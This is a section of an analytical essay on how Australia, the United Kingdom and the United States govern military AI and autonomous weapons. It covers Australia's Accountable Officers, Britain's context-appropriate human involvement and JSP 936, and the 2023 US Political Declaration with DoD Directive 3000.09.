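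Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group studied a hypothetical command system in which one operator manages several uncrewed vehicles at once. Its researchers found that Defence lacked an accountability framework for decisions made by and with AI, and called this a critical policy gap.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) fills much of that gap. Every AI capability must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for it at its current stage of the life cycle. When the capability moves to a new stage, such as from acquisition into service, a new officer takes over and the department must document the transfer. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must record and accept the technology's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the successor. Officials remain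 accountable for their earlier contributions and can't shed accountability by delegating a task.

For the aircraft, this would mean an inquiry could start with a list of names and a record of what each officer knew. The policy also addresses the 2018 disagreement about where legal review belongs in the life cycle. Personnel working on AI in a weapon must seek legal advice as early as possible, and the lawyers then decide whether an Article 36 review is necessary and at which stages.

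The policy still lacks the standards that Sanders found missing. The Accountable Officer must choose an appropriate "control model", which describes how people and the technology interact. The examples range from a human in the loop to machines teaming with other machines, and the department doesn't set a minimum level of human control for any type of weapon. An officer who let the aircraft attack without confirmation would have to answer for that choice, but it wouldn't break any rule in the policy. Documenting a risk also doesn't ensure that the next officer understands it. Someone who takes over the aircraft can read its error rate in the file but may be unable to tell whether the testers measured it properly.

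Despite these criticisms, Sanders thinks the system is worth keeping. It lets states discuss each legal question at the stage where it arises, instead of assessing compliance only once. It brings the many things that affect a weapon's behaviour into the legal assessment. Armed forces can also combine it with procedures they already use, such as the ADF's six-step targeting process. She calls it a "useful scaffold", but concedes that it mostly reframes existing practice and says Australia must now supply the missing details. This seems fair, since the nine stages make it easier for her to show where a standard is missing.

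### SafeGround's objection

SafeGround, which coordinates the Stop Killer Robots campaign in Australia, rejects the approach more fundamentally. In October 2019 a senior defence official, Peter Tesch, told a Senate hearing that all ADF weapons complied with Australia's legal obligations and would continue to do so. Caldwell (2020), in *Australia Out of the Loop*, a report for SafeGround, finds this hard to reconcile with Australia's refusal to rule out fully autonomous weapons. In her view such weapons would inevitably break IHL, because they can't apply distinction or proportionality in context. If so, an honest legal review would always reject them, and Australia would give up nothing by promising never to build them.

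The contradiction depends on Caldwell's premise, which Australia doesn't accept. She defines fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and Australia can reply that its nine stages provide that control. Her argument still gives the government a reason to announce in advance any kinds of autonomous weapon that its reviewers would always reject, such as one that hunts people through a crowded city. Australia would lose no weapon that it could lawfully use, and other countries would have a clearer idea of what its reviews require.

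Caldwell also argues that commanders are criminally responsible only for crimes they knew about or should have known about, and that this may not cover a weapon's unexpected choice of target. The Accountable Officers of 2026 don't fully solve this problem, because an officer can be answerable to the department for an accident without having the guilty mind that a criminal conviction requires. The same problem arises when a bomb's guidance fails, though autonomous weapons may make it more common.

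Some Australian parliamentarians have had doubts too. Devitt and Copeland recount that in 2015 a Senate committee was not convinced that existing law alone should govern autonomous weapons, and recommended that the government support international efforts to regulate them. In 2021 Defence told Josh Wilson, a member of parliament, that a ban or a new legal framework was premature because states lacked consensus and understanding of the technology. At the Group's meeting that September, the Australian delegation offered constructive suggestions on surface-level wording but rejected proposals to set out limits on autonomy, according to McNabb's *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* (2021), written with SafeGround.

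### Australia's position by 2026

Since then Australia has put much of its effort into legal reviews and into the Group itself. It co-sponsored the joint draft articles of 2023, and it hosted meetings on legal review in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 for government and outside experts. In August 2024 it submitted a working paper on these meetings to the Group (listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). In May 2025 Australia spoke in New York on behalf of 21 states, including France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and called the Group's progress promising (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2025).

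SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) objects that Australia insists on the CCW as the only forum, despite the CCW's consensus rule, and that it helped to narrow a General Assembly resolution in 2024. SafeGround also finds no clearly stated limits on autonomy in Australian policy. The 2026 policy settings don't add any, since they regulate how officials choose a control model but don't rule out any of the models.

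An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the formulas that Australia's allies use for human control, and its title describes the Australian standard as "yet" to be chosen. The news article *Australia invests billions in AI 'killer drones' while resisting global ban* (2026) reports that the government is still refining its position. Meanwhile, the government is spending 1.7 billion dollars on Ghost Shark, an autonomous underwater drone, and more than 2 billion on Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft. Both can carry out strikes, and in a trial in late 2025 a Ghost Bat shot down a fighter-class target drone with a missile.

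Ghost Bat is the closest real counterpart to the aircraft in the ADF concept. In evidence quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan called it semi-autonomous and said the air force always has a person in control of it, either on the ground or in another aircraft. On his account, Australia keeps more control over its best-known combat drone than its system of control would require. For now, the argument over strikes with no human intervention after deployment is about weapons that Australia wants to remain free to build.

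### Civilian technology and the nine stages

At the Group's first meeting, in November 2017, Australia raised a problem that its later paper handles less well. The Australian Mission in Geneva's *Australian Statement* (2017) said that private companies were taking over from governments in leading technological breakthroughs, and that technology designed for civilians "may easily be converted for military use". The delegation was thinking partly of proliferation. It warned that autonomous weapons need no traceable precursor materials and that cheap ones could reach armed groups or irresponsible governments.

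The system of control does little to prevent proliferation, because it governs only the forces that adopt it. Even for those forces, if a private company leads development, some of the most important design decisions may come before ministers have decided to acquire anything, and the people making them may not have a weapon in mind.

Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark fit this system without much difficulty because their developers can receive military requirements at stage 2. Boeing developed the first in partnership with the air force, and Anduril has a defence contract for the second. The system is harder to apply if the air force buys image-recognition software that a company developed for sorting holiday photographs and puts it in Ghost Bat, because the company has already finished design and development. Defence can still test the result at stage 3, train crews at stage 4 and restrict its use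 at stage 6. But under the ADF concept, Defence should also understand the "pedigree" of algorithms and data, and verify them before, during and after an operation. The company may be the only one that knows which images it used for training, and it may not want to share them.

None of the nine stages is specifically for such a supplier. Stage 2 can include one if Defence writes the necessary duties into a contract. A technical report by Australian defence scientists, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, suggests how. As Devitt and Copeland explain, contractors on higher-risk programs would have to draw up a formal plan for legal, ethical and assurance matters as part of the project's documents. The report grew out of a 2019 workshop with 104 participants from 45 organisations and doesn't represent official policy. Its method would work best when Defence is an important customer and the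 contractor is building something to order. A company with millions of civilian customers could decline the contract.

The 2026 policy settings explicitly cover "frontier models", the most advanced general-purpose models, as well as any capability that AI supports. They require AI to perform reliably against well-defined use cases and to be resilient to change or interference. Both requirements are harder to meet when a model has no fixed use and its developer keeps replacing it. The Australian Department of Defence also demands a clear chain of custody and responsibility, but only "within Defence", and every Accountable Officer is a defence official. If the photograph company sent out an update that made the aircraft worse at recognising ferries, the officer in charge would have to answer for the result, while the company's engineers would have only the duties written into their contract.

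## The United Kingdom's context-appropriate human involvement

Australia's nine stages show where people make decisions about a weapon, but not how much control a given weapon needs. Britain's position is that this depends on the weapon and the circumstances in which forces use it. In June 2022, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People could supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its operating parameters beforehand, so a weapon that nobody watches after launch can still satisfy the policy.

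### From touchpoints to a policy

For years, the ministry defined autonomous weapons partly by their ability to understand "higher level intent and direction", according to Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018). No weapon could do that at the time, so British officials could oppose autonomous weapons without opposing anything the UK owned or planned to buy. Article 36 thought that a 2018 doctrine note on human-machine teaming had loosened the definition, probably because of continued pressure from campaigners and members of parliament.

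In the same year Britain gave the Group a working paper on human-machine touchpoints. An expert paper on the human role in autonomous warfare followed in 2020. The Ministry of Defence summarised the approach of both papers in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), saying that authorised, qualified and experienced people exercise judgement at many points in the life cycle, and that some of these people work outside the ministry.

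The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) welcomed the second paper and agreed with two of its reasons for keeping human control: assigning responsibility and preserving dignity. But it feared that British policy would concentrate control in early research and development, and wanted more attention to control during operations. The Ministry of Defence (2021) replied that policy had not changed and that British weapons would always operate under human control. This hardly addressed the campaign's concern about when people would exercise that control.

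Moyes (2020) was more generous in *UK policy on autonomous weapons*. He found useful detail on human control scattered through British statements, and thought it could be the basis for an approach that many countries might share. In his view, the government obscured this by insisting that existing law was enough. Moyes also joined the ministry's AI ethics panel, which had no part in writing the policy on autonomous weapons.

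That policy appears in an annex to the 2022 document. Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". The Ministry of Defence describes the unacceptable weapons as those that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. Britain is therefore promising, in effect, that people will be involved to an appropriate degree. If setting limits in advance is appropriate involvement for a particular weapon, doing so is enough to stop it from being "fully autonomous".

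### A ship and a town

The ministry's favourite example is a warship under attack by hypersonic missiles. If a missile flies at 1.7 kilometres a second, about five times the speed of sound, and the ship's radar detects it 25 kilometres away, the missile will arrive in about fifteen seconds. In a paper for the Group, the ICRC (2019) said that a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, either a communication link or a physical control. The sailors may have the awareness and the physical control, but they don't have enough time, particularly if several missiles arrive together.

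So people have to exercise control earlier. Engineers decide what speeds, heights and headings make an object a target. The captain decides when to switch the defences to automatic and which parts of the sky they may cover. Other officers keep friendly aircraft out of those parts, and somebody switches the system off when the danger has passed. This can work well because few civilian objects fly towards a warship at the speeds that would make them targets.

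Suppose an armed drone spends ninety minutes over a town, looking for a rocket launcher mounted on a truck. The launcher looks much like a delivery lorry when it is under a tarpaulin. Its crew may park beside a clinic, and a queue may form outside the bakery next door. If the drone finds a likely truck after seventy minutes, the commander's information about the street is more than an hour old. But the truck will often stay parked for several minutes, so the drone can usually wait while a person looks at the image.

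| What matters | Ship's missile defence | Drone over a town |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About fifteen seconds | Often several minutes |
| How distinctive the target is | Very: few other objects fly like it | Not very: it resembles civilian lorries |
| Civilians nearby | Usually few | Many, and they move around |
| Cost of holding fire | Possibly the ship and its crew | Usually a missed chance, sometimes a rocket attack |
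| Suitable involvement | Limits set in advance and an off switch | A person approves each strike |

The last row is an interpretation, because the Ministry of Defence has said only that a fight at sea or a fast air-defence system "might warrant" more autonomy than a complex urban environment. The factors it lists include the purpose of use, the physical and digital environment, the likely threats, the risks in the system's behaviour and the regulations that apply.

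This list leaves out a useful distinction. Some facts determine how much a person needs to judge, such as the number of civilians or how easily the software confuses two kinds of truck. Others determine how easily a person can judge in time, such as the missile's speed or the quality of the radio link. On the ship, both kinds of fact favour advance limits. But if the enemy jams the drone's radio link over the town, they conflict, because the people in the bakery queue need as much protection as before but nobody can look at the image.

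If jamming would cut a drone's radio link, it is better to keep the drone on the ground, or to send it only where the commander can make the necessary judgements before launch. The ministry should agree, since it calls the requirement of lawful and ethical effect "immutable". But its policy doesn't rule out treating a lost radio link as a reason for less involvement. A commander might argue that jamming is part of the context, so limits set in advance have become the appropriate form of involvement. The ministry itself argued in 2022 that insisting on real-time supervision could needlessly constrain operational performance.

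### Who decides what is appropriate

Military lawyers and commanders share the decision. When a peer asked in 2022 how officers would know which weapons and uses were acceptable, the defence minister Baroness Goldie pointed in her written answer to the military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, who carry out the legal reviews. Their conclusions inform the instructions for using each weapon. Commanders then choose the mission parameters within those instructions and the rules of engagement.

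Since November 2024, project teams have also had to follow JSP 936, a joint service publication that binds the whole Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. Its first part, the ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires teams to state where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible in every context in which forces may use the system. If the air force has approved a drone for the open sea and wants to fly it over a town, the team must examine the human role again.

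Projects with greater ethical risk need more senior approval. The part of defence that runs a project approves it if the risks are minor or moderate. Projects with major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Those with severe or critical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. AI in weapons also merits "special attention".

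This rating's weakness is that it measures "residual" risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. A team that expects the drone's operator to catch the software's mistakes could rate the project as moderate, and senior ministry officials might then never ask whether the operator has the time and information to catch them. Rating the drone's risk before counting its safeguards would send more projects to senior officials and slow them down, but for weapons the delay seems worthwhile.

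### The Lords inquiry

A House of Lords committee spent 2023 studying AI in weapons. Drone Wars' *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) notes that the committee's members all came from Britain's political and security establishment and that their conclusions were hardly radical. The government's resistance to some of those conclusions is more revealing as a result.

In the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Lord Fairfax suggested that Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, is fully autonomous once a crew turns it on. James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, disagreed, saying that people are still involved in the context of its use. Paul Lincoln, then Second Permanent Secretary, added that people had programmed the scenarios in which it would fire.

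Cartlidge also brought up the anti-tank mine. No person interacts with it when a vehicle sets it off, but people designed it for a specific purpose, and Lincoln said that British forces would put up signs around the minefield. If a mine counts as being under human control, then so could almost any drone with sensible limits. But signs can warn drivers about a mine because it stays where soldiers put it, and they can't warn a town which lorry a drone will hit.

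The committee published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. It found "context-appropriate human control" difficult to define because it depends on factors such as the system's transparency, the operator's training, and where and for how long forces deploy the system. It wanted the government to ensure human control at every stage of the life cycle, particularly over the selection and attack of targets. It also said operators should have the knowledge, confidence and capacity to override a weapon where necessary. The committee recommended defining a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that needs nothing more from its operator after activation to find, choose and attack targets with lethal force.

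In its February 2024 reply, the Ministry of Defence accepted that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It also agreed with the recommendation on training, but said operators need less technical knowledge than engineers. It refused to adopt the definition because it feared that campaigners and other governments would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, at a time when Russia was fighting in Ukraine.

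Five months earlier, Cartlidge had read the committee an American definition of autonomous weapons with nearly the same wording and called it helpful. The difference is that the committee was defining "fully" autonomous weapons. Its wording would arguably have made Phalanx, in its automatic mode, a fully autonomous weapon, which Britain had promised not to have. Britain would then have had to abandon the promise, retire the gun or argue for an exception. One peer made a similar point in the April 2024 debate in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), saying that without a definition, the government can go on asserting that it has no such weapons.

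The minister, Lord Minto, told the same debate that Britain would always have context-appropriate human involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control" (Parallel Parliament). Whether the second follows from the first depends on what people are supposed to control. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016) gives Article 36's full phrase as "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Involvement at many stages of a weapon's life can give people meaningful control over the weapon in general without giving anyone control over a particular strike. The ministry has adopted the campaigners' phrase without "over individual attacks", the part that caused most of the disagreement.

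### Does a flexible standard need a minimum?

British ministers and officials give several reasons, of varying quality, for refusing to fix a minimum level of human control. The ship example is a good reason not to demand live supervision everywhere, but critics of the British approach can accept that. Even Amoroso and Tamburrini, whose scheme is among the strictest, would let software defend occupied sites and vehicles against missiles as long as a supervisor can abort. A government could set one minimum for missile defence and a higher one for attacks in towns.

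The ministry also objects that definitions are based on what a weapon could do, without accounting for the controls on it. A drone that can attack by itself, but that engineers have locked so that an operator must approve each shot, might fall under a ban because of an ability it never uses. This is a fair complaint about some definitions, but it doesn't apply to a rule about use. If a rule required a person to approve every target in a populated area, the locked drone would comply.

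The pace of technology is another objection to fixed definitions. The United Kingdom's *Characterization of LAWS*, a statement to the Group in 2023, warned that definitions could draw arbitrary lines. Its *Risk mitigation and confidence-building measures* called for regulation that fits the particular technology and the way forces use it. An expert witness told the Lords, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that new systems would soon fall outside any hard and fast definition. These points count against rules about sensors or learning methods, but much less against rules about what a person must know before an attack. The principles of IHL, which Cartlidge himself praised for lasting perhaps 150 years, have lasted because they regulate conduct rather than equipment.

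The political argument is that Britain would restrict itself while its adversaries ignored the rules. Minto said that a swift treaty "would be a gift to our adversaries", Computer Weekly reports. That may be true, but Britain could adopt a minimum for its own forces without any treaty, and change it later. It already accepted that some general limits are possible when it co-sponsored draft articles in 2023 against autonomous weapons that by their nature could not be used lawfully.

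A stronger argument for flexibility, which British officials make less often, is that a minimum standard encourages forces to do no more than it requires. If a rule requires a person to approve each target, a force can comply by having one exhausted operator approve a target every few seconds. A better rule would require enough time and information for a real decision, but how much is enough depends on the situation. A minimum can therefore exclude only the worst cases, such as an unsupervised drone that picks out trucks in a busy town, and must leave the rest to judgement.

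Excluding them would still be useful, because outsiders can't check a standard that the ministry sets, interprets and applies by itself. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked Lincoln when the government would go back to publishing the outcomes of legal reviews. Cartlidge answered that publication was subject to national security. According to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, the ministry already has a scale that runs from human-operated systems to highly autonomous ones, which make independent decisions within goals that people define. It could publish an example for each step, with the human involvement it considers appropriate and the reasons. Professor Christian Enemark told the parliamentary committee that the British concept might gain traction and that it would be helpful to work through what it means, and published cases would be a good way to do so.

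The Ministry of Defence says it cannot list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. Examples that describe the circumstances of use would avoid this problem.

### Bought-in and adaptive AI

JSP 936 is more demanding about AI from outside suppliers than anything in Australia's 2019 paper. It covers large language models as well as weapons software, but excludes common office tools where the risk is low. "Must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended practice. For a system that the ministry buys, or one that changes in service, the main duties are as follows:

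- Planning. The team must seek legal advice and assess the ethical risks at the outset. If the system will go on learning in service, the plan should explain how people will control the changes and keep checking the results.
- Requirements. The team must identify the hazards that AI introduces and describe the conditions in which the system has to work.
- Purchase. Bought-in AI must meet the same level of confidence as the ministry's own. Suppliers must prove their competence and justify any third-party software they build on. Someone must trace and document the origin of all training and test data. Contracts should consider continued access to data, algorithms and models.
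- Adaptation. If the product is a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle, the team must identify how military conditions differ from the ones its designers expected, and test for any loss of performance. Before anyone reuses an existing model, the official who owns the risk must have enough information about its assumptions, errors and weaknesses.
- Testing. Testers must cover the whole range of intended conditions, including the edges, and show that the system behaves safely outside them. After an update they must test old behaviours as well as new ones, because further training can make a model lose abilities it had before.
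- Use. Operating units must monitor the system and its surroundings. If it behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until the appropriate officials have reviewed it.

The duty to trace all training data would be very hard to meet for a general-purpose model trained on a large part of the internet. The ministry allows "tailoring" in such cases, but a team that can't comply with a requirement must assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note calls the whole directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", so its compulsory duties are less strict than they sound. The ministry still must not adopt an AI system if it can't establish how the system will behave and the resulting risk is too high.

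The recommendation on contracts may matter more in practice than some of the compulsory duties, because testers can't check an update they don't know about. Unless the contract requires the supplier to announce changes, or lets the ministry keep the old version, the retesting rules may never be applied.

Lincoln told the Lords that the ministry would have to repeat its legal review of a weapon if the weapon's software taught itself to do something substantially different. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes added that the forces were looking at assessments in the field, but were "probably not there yet". The committee asked what thresholds would trigger a new review, and the government replied only that a new review would be appropriate after "material changes".

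Suppose an update helps the drone find 95 per cent of rocket launchers instead of 90, but doubles the number of lorries it mistakes for launchers. The supplier might call this an improvement. The lawyers who approved the drone on the old error rate ought to review it again, but without a threshold, whether they do depends on whether somebody considers the change material.

Lord Browne asked whether a system could pass review if even its makers didn't understand its inner workings. Lincoln answered that the system would have to prove reliable. JSP 936 also accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. Relying on testing is reasonable for the ship, because testers can fire at many similar targets in similar conditions. It is less reassuring for the drone, because tests can't cover every street where it may have to tell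 a launcher from a lorry.

### The officials who answer for it

Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure proper assurance of all its AI projects. The officer, usually through delegates, must also be satisfied that AI developed abroad meets British policy. When a system moves to another organisation, the officer handing it over must check that the recipient has working lines of accountability, and the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk. Every year each organisation's board sends the Second Permanent Secretary a statement of ethical assurance, supported by evidence that auditors can check.

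Australia's 2026 policy instead requires an Accountable Officer for each AI capability. The British officer answers for the processes of a whole organisation, which may run dozens of AI projects, and can hardly know each one well. The closest British counterpart to Australia's Accountable Officer is the duty holder. Under the 2022 policy, duty holders should refuse a system unless they are satisfied that they can control it to a degree that matches the risks. If the drone hit a lorry full of refugees, an inquiry might find the senior officer's processes sound but would still have to ask why the duty holder accepted the drone.

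JSP 936 leaves most of the more junior roles to each organisation, and many of the tools for applying it were unfinished when it came out. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the senior officers' work so far, still treats the 2022 principles and JSP 936 as the basis of British policy. On the report's official page, the ministry calls this work the start of a journey. The Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for practitioners. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook broadly follows the life cycle of an AI system and indicates what evidence the ministry expects from suppliers.

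By 2026 the term "context-appropriate" had spread from British policy into the Group's drafts. In Britain, the difficulty was putting the policy into practice. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examined the requirements of JSP 936 and the practical problems of applying them. The ministry had promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the first review was due in November 2026.

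## The 2023 US Political Declaration on military AI

In February 2023 the United States tried to persuade other governments to adopt common practices for military AI, many of them based on the Pentagon's own policies. It set them out in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a short, non-binding statement that governments can endorse and that is separate from the CCW. The State Department unveiled the declaration on 16 February in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised.

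The State Department still had no endorsers of the Declaration to announce in October 2023, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. The United States then revised the text, and on 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) reports 47 endorsers later that month, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 54 by March 2024.

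The endorsers include Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China did not endorse the Declaration, the South China Morning Post reported, and Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan are also missing from the list that the State Department (2023) published in November. Many of the endorsers are NATO members, and NATO had already adopted similar principles in 2021, so endorsing the Declaration probably required few changes from them.

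### From payroll to targeting

The Declaration covers "military AI capabilities" of every kind, while the other four texts deal with weapons or the use of force. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains that these capabilities include weapons as well as software that advises commanders, analyses intelligence, pays soldiers or helps decide whom to promote. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, but his co-author Chris Jenks, who advises the US Army's top lawyer on the law of war, did not.

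Decision support is the most important addition. Suppose a program analyzes drone footage and intercepted radio traffic, then ranks buildings by how likely each is to contain an enemy headquarters. An officer picks one and orders an artillery strike. Since the officer selects the target, a treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to the program. But if the program mistakes a school with a large radio mast for a headquarters and the officer trusts it, the children are in as much danger as if an autonomous weapon had made the same mistake.

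*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes to solve this problem by treating target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right. The Declaration makes this unnecessary because it applies to the ranking program whether or not anybody calls it a weapon.

The disadvantage is that the same ten measures have to suit both missiles and payroll software, so they rely heavily on words such as "appropriate", "relevant" and "sufficiently". Steene and Jenks argue that testing and safeguards should be stricter when the possible consequences of failure are more serious. This is sensible, but each government judges for itself how serious those consequences are.

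### The measures over the life cycle

In Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a copy of the November text, the measures carry the letters A to J. Three of them are general. States should make their armed forces adopt the principles (A), take steps such as legal reviews to ensure lawful use (B), and minimise unintended bias (D). The other seven place control at particular stages of the life cycle. For the ranking program, they would work roughly like this:

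- Senior oversight (C). Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". The program would presumably qualify, because its output leads to strikes. The measure doesn't mention use, which Steene and Jenks say other measures cover.
- Care (E). The relevant personnel should exercise appropriate care in development, deployment and use. The engineers might ask at the outset which civilian buildings have as many antennas as a headquarters.
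- Auditable methods (F). The state's own defence personnel should be able to examine the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. An auditor might find that all the training footage came from a desert. Outsiders gain no right to look.
- Trained users (G). Those who use the program, or approve its use, should understand it well enough to make "context-informed judgments". Training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without much thought.
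- Well-defined uses (H). The program should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and engineers should design it for them.
- Testing and monitoring (I). Testers should check its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses and across its entire life cycle. If it learns or updates continuously, someone should make sure that critical safety features haven't degraded.
- Safeguards (J). The force should be able to detect unintended consequences and respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating the system.

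The testing measure depends on the clause on well-defined uses. If the army defines the program's use as finding brigade headquarters in open country, from footage less than six hours old, testers can collect footage of that kind and count the program's errors. If officers later use the program in a city, they can learn little from those results about how it will perform there. Steene and Jenks add that defining a system's use more vaguely makes unintended functions or outcomes more likely.

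The Declaration doesn't say how narrow a use has to be, though. An army could call "support for targeting" a well-defined use, which would leave its testers no obvious point at which to stop testing. The clause also doesn't expressly forbid officers to use a system for something else. On a lenient reading, a government complies if it wrote down a use when it bought the system. A stricter reading makes more sense, because the testing measure covers only the defined uses, and a system used for anything else may never have passed a relevant test. On either reading, the clause is an awkward fit for a general-purpose model.

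The monitoring duty is narrower than Britain's rule that testers must check old behaviours as well as new ones after an update. For example, an update to the ranking program might leave intact a safety feature that keeps known hospitals off the list, but make the program worse at telling schools from headquarters. Someone who monitored only the critical safety features would miss this. The general duty to test over the whole life cycle should catch the problem, but only if the army repeats its accuracy tests after updates.

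Anybody can switch off a ranking program, but the shells may have landed by the time someone notices the mistake. The useful safeguards are therefore the ones that work before the strike, such as a rule that an analyst must confirm each building from a second source. Measure J also does not require a human to disengage the system. Steene and Jenks give the example of a space rocket with an AI system that monitors its flight and triggers self-destruction faster than a person could. This is clearly an advantage in a rocket launch, but a state could satisfy the measure by giving a weapon an automatic cut-off and leave nobody able to call off an attack.

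### What the revision removed

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* describes the measures in the declaration's February version. The November version is weaker on human control.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on their use | No clause |
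| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" only |
| Legal compliance | "Effective steps" | "Appropriate steps" |
| Disengaging or deactivating | States should build in the ability | One example of an appropriate safeguard |

The revised text contains no explicit call for human control or human judgement. The closest provisions are that accountability for military AI includes use "within a responsible human chain of command and control", and that trained personnel should make context-informed judgements. Neither provision specifies what a person must decide before an attack. For example, an officer who approves the ranking program for a six-month campaign has made a judgement about its use, even if a more junior officer then accepts every building on its list.

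The United States, Britain and France had already made the commitment in the deleted nuclear clause in a joint paper, which the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes. They submitted that paper to a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 2022, and deleting the clause from the Declaration did not cancel the pledge. Perhaps the drafters saw little point in asking dozens of countries without nuclear weapons to promise how they would control them. But the clause was the most definite statement about human control in the February text, and those countries could have supported it without giving anything up.

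The United States also had a domestic rule for a time. A framework that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 prohibited AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on starting or ending nuclear use (quoted in DiNapoli, *The End of the Loop*, 2026). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", so the prohibition may have lapsed. A bill then before the Senate would forbid the military to use AI to decide on a nuclear launch, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

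### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The phrase about human judgement came from the Pentagon's own rules for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive took effect on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the State Department announced the Declaration, and replaced a version from November 2012.

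Judgement over the use of force is different from control over the weapon, so the decisions the Harpy's planners make before launch could be enough to meet the standard. The United States told the Group in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that no single level of judgement suits every situation. The standard resembles the British one and has the same weakness, since the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate.

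People often misunderstand this policy. While the 2012 version was still in force, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in it. The policy also doesn't ban any type of weapon, as Lawfare explains, but determines which weapons need extra scrutiny. Even so, a Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong if it means that a person approves each target. The official may have meant only that a person is responsible for using the weapon, but by that definition the Harpy also has a human in the loop.

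The extra scrutiny is a senior review, which happens twice:

1. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the proposal. They consider, for example, whether the design will allow the necessary human judgement and whether there are plans to test it realistically.
2. Before the armed forces field the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the reviewers look at what the tests actually showed. By then lawyers must also have completed their review.

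Several kinds of system are exempt from the review, including missile defences that a crew supervises on its own ship or base. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the 2023 revision left the core of the policy unchanged. The revision clarified the procedure and created a working group to support the reviewers. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office led the revision, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023) that he wanted people inside and outside the department to understand the policy the same way. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would work as a green light, because project managers now knew which requirements they had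 to meet.

It is hard to say how much the review restrains anyone. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no project had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or any that did had received waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the waiver a significant loophole that remained after the revision. The criticism is fair, although an army at war would probably want a provision like it. Publishing the number of waivers each year would show whether they had become routine, while revealing little about any weapon.

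### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, giving the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon must then review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) wrote *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and no report of its publication had appeared by early December.

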